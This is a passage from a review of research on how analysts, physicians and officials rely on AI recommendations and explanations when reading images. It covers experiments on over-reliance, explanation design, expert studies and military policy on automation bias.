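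This affects how to interpret a newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the results, covering 420 papers on generative AI up to October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone than studies in which it did not (p = 0.002).

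That may mean that explanations from generative AI are more useful, or that they make people agree more often with a system that is usually right. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They report no similar benefit when comparing the human-AI combination with the better of the human or the AI alone.

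These averages are not a safe guide to work with images, because the results in the 2024 analysis varied significantly with the type of data. Few experiments of this kind seem to have used visual material. Of the 29 results Fok and Weld list, only three concern image classification, one concerns the cooking videos, and one concerns judging the fat content of food.

### Asking for a first judgement

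In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested measures to encourage careful thinking, such as requiring users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or making them wait for the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, the measures reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations, but also of right ones. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that let its staff choose between versions might well lose the benefit.

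If a first judgement takes 20 seconds, an analyst who reviews 300 clips will spend an extra 100 minutes. An organisation could limit this time by requiring first judgements only for the most important questions, or for a random sample that would also show how often the analyst and the system disagree.

### Showing explanations selectively or withholding the answer

Bansal and colleagues tried adapting explanations to the AI's confidence. People always saw reasons for the AI's answer, and when its confidence was below about 89 per cent, they also saw reasons for the alternative. For the reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in the low-confidence half, where people saw reasons for both answers.

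People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. When they doubted its answer, they still had to work out the right one, and they had little help with errors it made with high confidence. Selective display depends on the confidence score, so if a VLM assigns high confidence to most of its mistakes, the tool will present one-sided reasons for the very answers that need checking.

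A more drastic option is to withhold the answer and show evidence for and against each possibility. For the radar question, the tool could list the features that suggest each type and leave the choice to the analyst. Fok and Weld think this could make people less likely to fix on one answer, but they expect it to take more effort. They did not test it. Bansal and colleagues add that users would lose much of the time the AI was meant to save. The evidence can also mislead even without an answer, as the misplaced boxes may have done in Indrehus and colleagues' test with documents.

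### Explaining through conversation

A chat that lets users ask for the explanation they want might encourage them to think more critically. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy from 11 features, such as income and credit history. Everyone gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, which was right 70 per cent of the time, and then answered again.

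One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as the features that mattered most and the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Two groups received the same explanations through a scripted chat, and one of these groups was also asked to compare the AI's reasons with its own. The last group could type questions to a chat assistant running on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

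The table includes RAIR, which measures good corrections accepted, and RSR, which measures right first answers kept.

| | Average minutes | Agreed with AI | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 52 | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat with comparison | 45 | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
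| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four forms of explanation made people give up more of their own right answers, and the GPT-4 chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the RSR figures are rough, but the drop is large and appears in every group. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study, and its long sessions may have tired people.

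He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju attribute the over-reliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. This fits the GPT-4 group, which had the poorest understanding of which features drove the AI's decisions. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation on the wider project, reports that explanations by analogy may create the same illusion.

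Everyone in the experiment committed to an answer before seeing the advice, yet many still abandoned right answers after exploring the explanations. A first judgement may protect people less against wrong advice when a persuasive explanation follows it.

None of the explanations in the loan task could establish whether an applicant would repay, so the verification account implies that they would not help. A conversation about an image could offer more, because an analyst who doubts a reading of a number plate could ask for an enlarged crop and compare the characters with the model's reading. If the analyst asks only why the model gave that reading, the reply may be fluent and detailed but give them nothing to check.

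## Evidence from working analysts and other professional image readers

Most of the experiments described so far used online workers and students. Working analysts usually know their material better, have other sources to compare it with and must answer for their mistakes, so they may treat recommendations differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of AI systems that help people analyse data. Compared with crowd workers, experts doing their own kind of work tended to over-rely on the AI less or not at all. One likely reason is that experts can judge many cases from the raw data, so they depend less on the explanation of any single recommendation. The insect study fits this pattern, because trained people lost trust when they saw wrong labels and novices did not. But results from studies of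 experts conflict even when the AI systems worked in similar ways, and much of the data was in tables rather than images.

### What analysts say they want

In 2022 CETaS, the security research centre at the UK's Alan Turing Institute, published a study of how intelligence analysts could work with machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers consulted stakeholders and concluded that explanations should depend on who receives them. A data scientist needs different information than an analyst or an oversight body does, but the technical explanations available were mostly mathematical. The researchers also recommended that analysts help test prototypes and interfaces, and that developers build the tools into the software analysts already use.

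Ten analysts with government and military experience took part in interviews and design sessions for *SmartBook* (2023), a system that drafts situation reports. The main themes of the design sessions were efficiency, transparency and freedom to customise the tool. In the interviews, the analysts were divided about their role in training and guiding the AI. Some analysts may therefore not want to correct editable explanations like those of the Raytheon BBN team.

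In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) collected incidents in which trust in an AI technology used for intelligence work had grown or collapsed. They found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. This method bases the answers on real experience instead of general wishes, but people may remember one dramatic failure better than months of routine use. An incident that raised someone's trust also didn't necessarily improve their decisions.

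Analysts who review transactions gave more specific answers in interviews for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They wanted explanations they could easily check against other parts of the data or their team's usual practice, and they wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier transactions. A video tool could offer both. If it labels a clip "loading activity" because a person is carrying a crate, it could link to the frames that show the crate and add that analysts had confirmed the label in 70 of the last 100 clips where it gave the same reason. Somebody would have to record whether analysts confirmed each label, which few of the displays in earlier experiments required.

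One of these analysts read each explanation carefully and double-checked it, but expected to work faster if trust in the explanations grew. After a run of good explanations, the analyst would then check less and be more likely to miss a bad one.

### What senior officials want to know

The people who act on an analyst's report may never see the image. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how UK analysts should present findings that depend partly on AI. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned this later CETaS project. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received results from a fictitious classifier in a scenario about election security.

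The officials questioned these results much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they asked for support from sources they could understand. Only a minority wanted technical details, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the model. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause. They were willing to let an AI result start an investigation, but not to take high-stakes action on it alone. In the depot example, they might accept that trucks had arrived overnight but want other evidence that the trucks were there to move ammunition.

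Unlike an explanation, a second source may show that the trucks were loading ammunition, even if nobody knows how the classifier reached its label. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people benefit from being able to verify an answer. But the second source has to be independent, since a written report based on the same satellite picture would add little. Hughes and colleagues also warn that corroborating results by hand could use up the time AI saved.

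Participants generally agreed that most final reports need only mention that AI was used, without explaining it, because the analyst had already taken its limitations into account. If AI played a peripheral role, such as helping to corroborate a source, even that mention might be unnecessary. Opaque systems could also be useful at earlier stages, as long as interpretable reporting supported any result that later informed a high-stakes decision. One interviewee thought extra detail about a tool could backfire by leading officials to give it more weight than other sources.

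This leaves the analyst to judge how reliable the system is. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts start with technical measures such as error rates, reduce them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine those two into one rating of statistical confidence. The rating would help them choose from the standard terms UK analysts use for probability.

Such a rating is easy to read but can hide what an analyst most needs to know, which is how often the flagged clips are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clips show loading, and a classifier flags 18 of those and 49 of the other 980. It is right about 949 clips, so its accuracy is 95 per cent, but only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. An official who read "95 per cent accurate" beside a flagged clip would probably be far too confident in it.

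The exercise recorded what officials said and asked for, but it did not measure whether they accepted correct results and rejected wrong ones. The officials also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than they would be on a busy day.

### Identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured decisions instead of opinions, in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries: the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK. Respondents used an aircraft's visible features to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

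In most rounds, respondents then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice came with no explanation.

Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was well tested, they switched most often on a human's advice, but when testing was still under way, they switched more often on an AI's. The table shows how the estimated probability of switching after AI advice varied with their background in AI.

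| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming or using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding. On their account, people with no background are wary of AI, people with some background over-rely on it, and people with the most background are better balanced.

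The switching rate alone can't establish this, because it combines good and bad switches. A fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that people rejected more wrong advice, more right advice or both. In a separate analysis of people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. That suggests better judgement about when to switch, although the analysis leaves out people who wrongly kept their first answer. The estimates for the most knowledgeable people are also uncertain, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly.

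The respondents were members of the public, not analysts. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple identification task that fairly junior military staff might do. Whether they were right is partly a question for a later experiment.

### The same task with military cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main comparison used AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

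| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public on either measure. The true difference may be larger, because wrong advice on a question with two possible answers can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice made the public give up about 35 per cent of their right answers and the cadets about 10 per cent. These estimates are rough because time pressure probably made first answers less accurate.

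Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, and conclude that military training does not reduce aversion to algorithms. This conclusion is doubtful because the researchers seem to have counted many people as rejecting the AI's advice when they kept an answer it agreed with. Only about half the advice was correct, so 45 per cent of all rounds would be about 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. Yet cadets usually identified aircraft correctly in practice, so correct advice would usually have matched their first answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about under-reliance.

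It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its students about AI, and the cadets scored higher on every measure of AI background. But in the researchers' statistical model, neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may have been more motivated, or more used to making decisions under pressure. The public sample also came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

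Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Across AI and human advisers, they switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds with that description and in 4.6 per cent without it, while the public made almost no distinction. Paying attention to test results is sensible in real work, but it brought no benefit in this experiment because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, whatever the description said. A false claim of extensive testing would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

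### Experiments with intelligence analysts

Few experiments have tested intelligence analysts on images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 analysts employed by the US government. In 2024 they judged whether pictures of people were real photographs or AI-generated images. They had no AI adviser, so the experiment measured their own ability to read images. That ability limits how well they could catch an adviser's mistakes.

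Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session and then judged 40 more. Analysts had unlimited time to judge the images and could zoom in. The trainer showed 50 generated images and seven real ones, and pointed out signs of AI generation such as malformed hands, plastic-looking skin, garbled text, inconsistent shadows and historically implausible scenes. The trainer also warned against relying on any single sign.

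Before training, the analysts were right 72 per cent of the time. Afterwards their accuracy was 9 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 15.4. Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. In earlier training studies, by contrast, people caught more fakes but also became more suspicious of real pictures. The analysts here apparently learned that an odd detail doesn't always mean an image is fake.

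Half the analysts saw one set of images first and half saw the other, so easier images can't explain the improvement. Practice might explain some of it, because everyone judged the second set after the training and 40 earlier attempts. The images also came from older generators, and newer ones make fewer of the mistakes the trainer described.

The starting figure of 72 per cent is a reason not to assume that expert review will catch an AI system's errors. Suppose a detector of fake images were right 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who overruled it at every disagreement would still be right only 72 per cent of the time. To improve on the detector, the analyst would have to know when to overrule it. A display that marked a malformed hand or an inconsistent shadow might help with that, but Kamali and colleagues did not test one.

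Research on how analysts use stated confidence is also at an early stage. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025) considers how foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include current VLMs, should express uncertainty to analysts. It comes from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), whose staff took part in the leaf experiment. PNNL acknowledges that it is unclear how analysts engage with stated uncertainty and how far it affects their trust and reliance, and has proposed a research design to find out.

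### Physicians reading chest X-rays

Medicine offers better evidence about professionals who see an image, a recommendation and an explanation together. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, tested 220 physicians, including radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. For half of them, the explanation marked the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. For the others, it compared the X-ray with an image from an earlier case.

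When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw marked regions made the correct diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw example images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Physicians also spent less time considering advice that came with a marked region, and they sided with it faster whether or not it was right. The researchers treat this speed as a sign of trust.

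These results suggest that professional training does not remove the risk of over-reliance. They don't show how much of the over-reliance the explanations caused, because the study compared two kinds of explanation with each other and not with advice alone. The X-rays with wrong advice may also have been difficult to read.

Example images did less well here than labelled photographs did in the leaf experiment, perhaps because the leaf photographs included the closest alternative species. A single typical case of the suggested disease gives a physician less basis for questioning the suggestion. Marked regions are quick to check. A radiologist who sees a collapsed lung at the marked spot can confirm the diagnosis at once, but one who looks only there may miss something elsewhere on the image.

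Imagery analysis differs from radiology in ways that probably make appropriate reliance harder:

- A chest X-ray shows the same part of the body from a standard angle. An analyst may receive a clear satellite picture in the morning and dark, shaky video from a drone in the afternoon.
- Physicians can often order another scan, run a laboratory test or see how the patient responds to treatment. Analysts may get no such confirmation.
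- Diseases do not try to deceive anyone. A military opponent may put decoys in the open, and a map that correctly highlights a convincing decoy would make the wrong answer more persuasive.
- Radiologists choose among recognised findings, whereas analysts often have to decide what an unfamiliar activity means.

Analysts also have the advantage that they can often compare pictures of the same place over weeks, and many have more than a few minutes for an important judgement. The X-ray results are therefore a reason to test highlighted regions on analysts, but not a basis for predicting the outcome.

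### What DARPA's programme concluded

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the programme, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, particularly on unusual cases. The retrospective also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user and task.

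Most of these lessons are consistent with the experiments described earlier. The maze studies found the same effect of difficulty, and some participants in Alipour and colleagues' 90-person experiment felt overwhelmed. The claim that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is less certain. It fits the Alipour experiment, but Bansal and colleagues found the reverse for beer reviews and law questions. The retrospective summarises work by many teams that used different systems and measures, so it doesn't estimate how much an analyst would gain.

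In 2022, DARPA announced another programme involving analysts, Environment-driven Conceptual Learning (ECOLE). It aims to build systems that keep learning about objects and activities from pictures and language, and that work with people to analyse images, video and multimedia documents when time is short. Such a system might represent a truck as an object with wheels, a cab and a cargo bed. An analyst could correct one part of that description, for example by adding that some trucks have tracks at the back.

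This approach is closer to the Raytheon BBN team's editable explanations than to a heat map, because the description would be part of what the system uses to recognise trucks. If that works, it could reduce the gap between the explanation and what the model does. Experiments with users, rather than the programme's stated aims, would still be needed to show whether analysts notice a wrong description and whether their corrections improve the system.

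### Stated policy and measured effect

Armed forces already use AI to analyse images in operations. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. Using it, one Army corps needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

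These figures measure speed and staffing. They don't show how many identifications were wrong, how many of those errors reviewers caught, or whether any explanation helped the reviewers. Faster work may also leave less time for each check. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, people under time pressure will check less unless the tool makes checking very quick.

Governments have acknowledged the risk of over-reliance in general terms. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that calls for training staff to understand what these systems can and can't do, so that they are less likely to over-rely on them. A May 2025 draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls for states to take measures against automation bias, the usual term for over-reliance. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, neither provision sets a maximum level of over-reliance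 or specifies how to measure it.

Hughes and colleagues recommend more specific steps for UK intelligence, including formal accreditation for AI systems, standard wording for their limitations, training for analysts and officials, and short expert briefings before high-stakes decisions. They also want technical details to be available on request, so that reports stay readable for people who don't need them. These recommendations are based on interviews and one exercise, so an agency that adopted them would still need to test whether its staff then rejected more wrong results without rejecting more right ones.

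Many policies rely mainly on human review as a safeguard. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that over-reliance can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, even when that person formally has the last word. Training the reviewer may not be enough, because the organisation also shapes the decision. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people. Errors in the automated system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles contributed, as did an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. When the standard procedure is to follow the machine, a reviewer who suspects an error needs time and authority, as well as training, to intervene.
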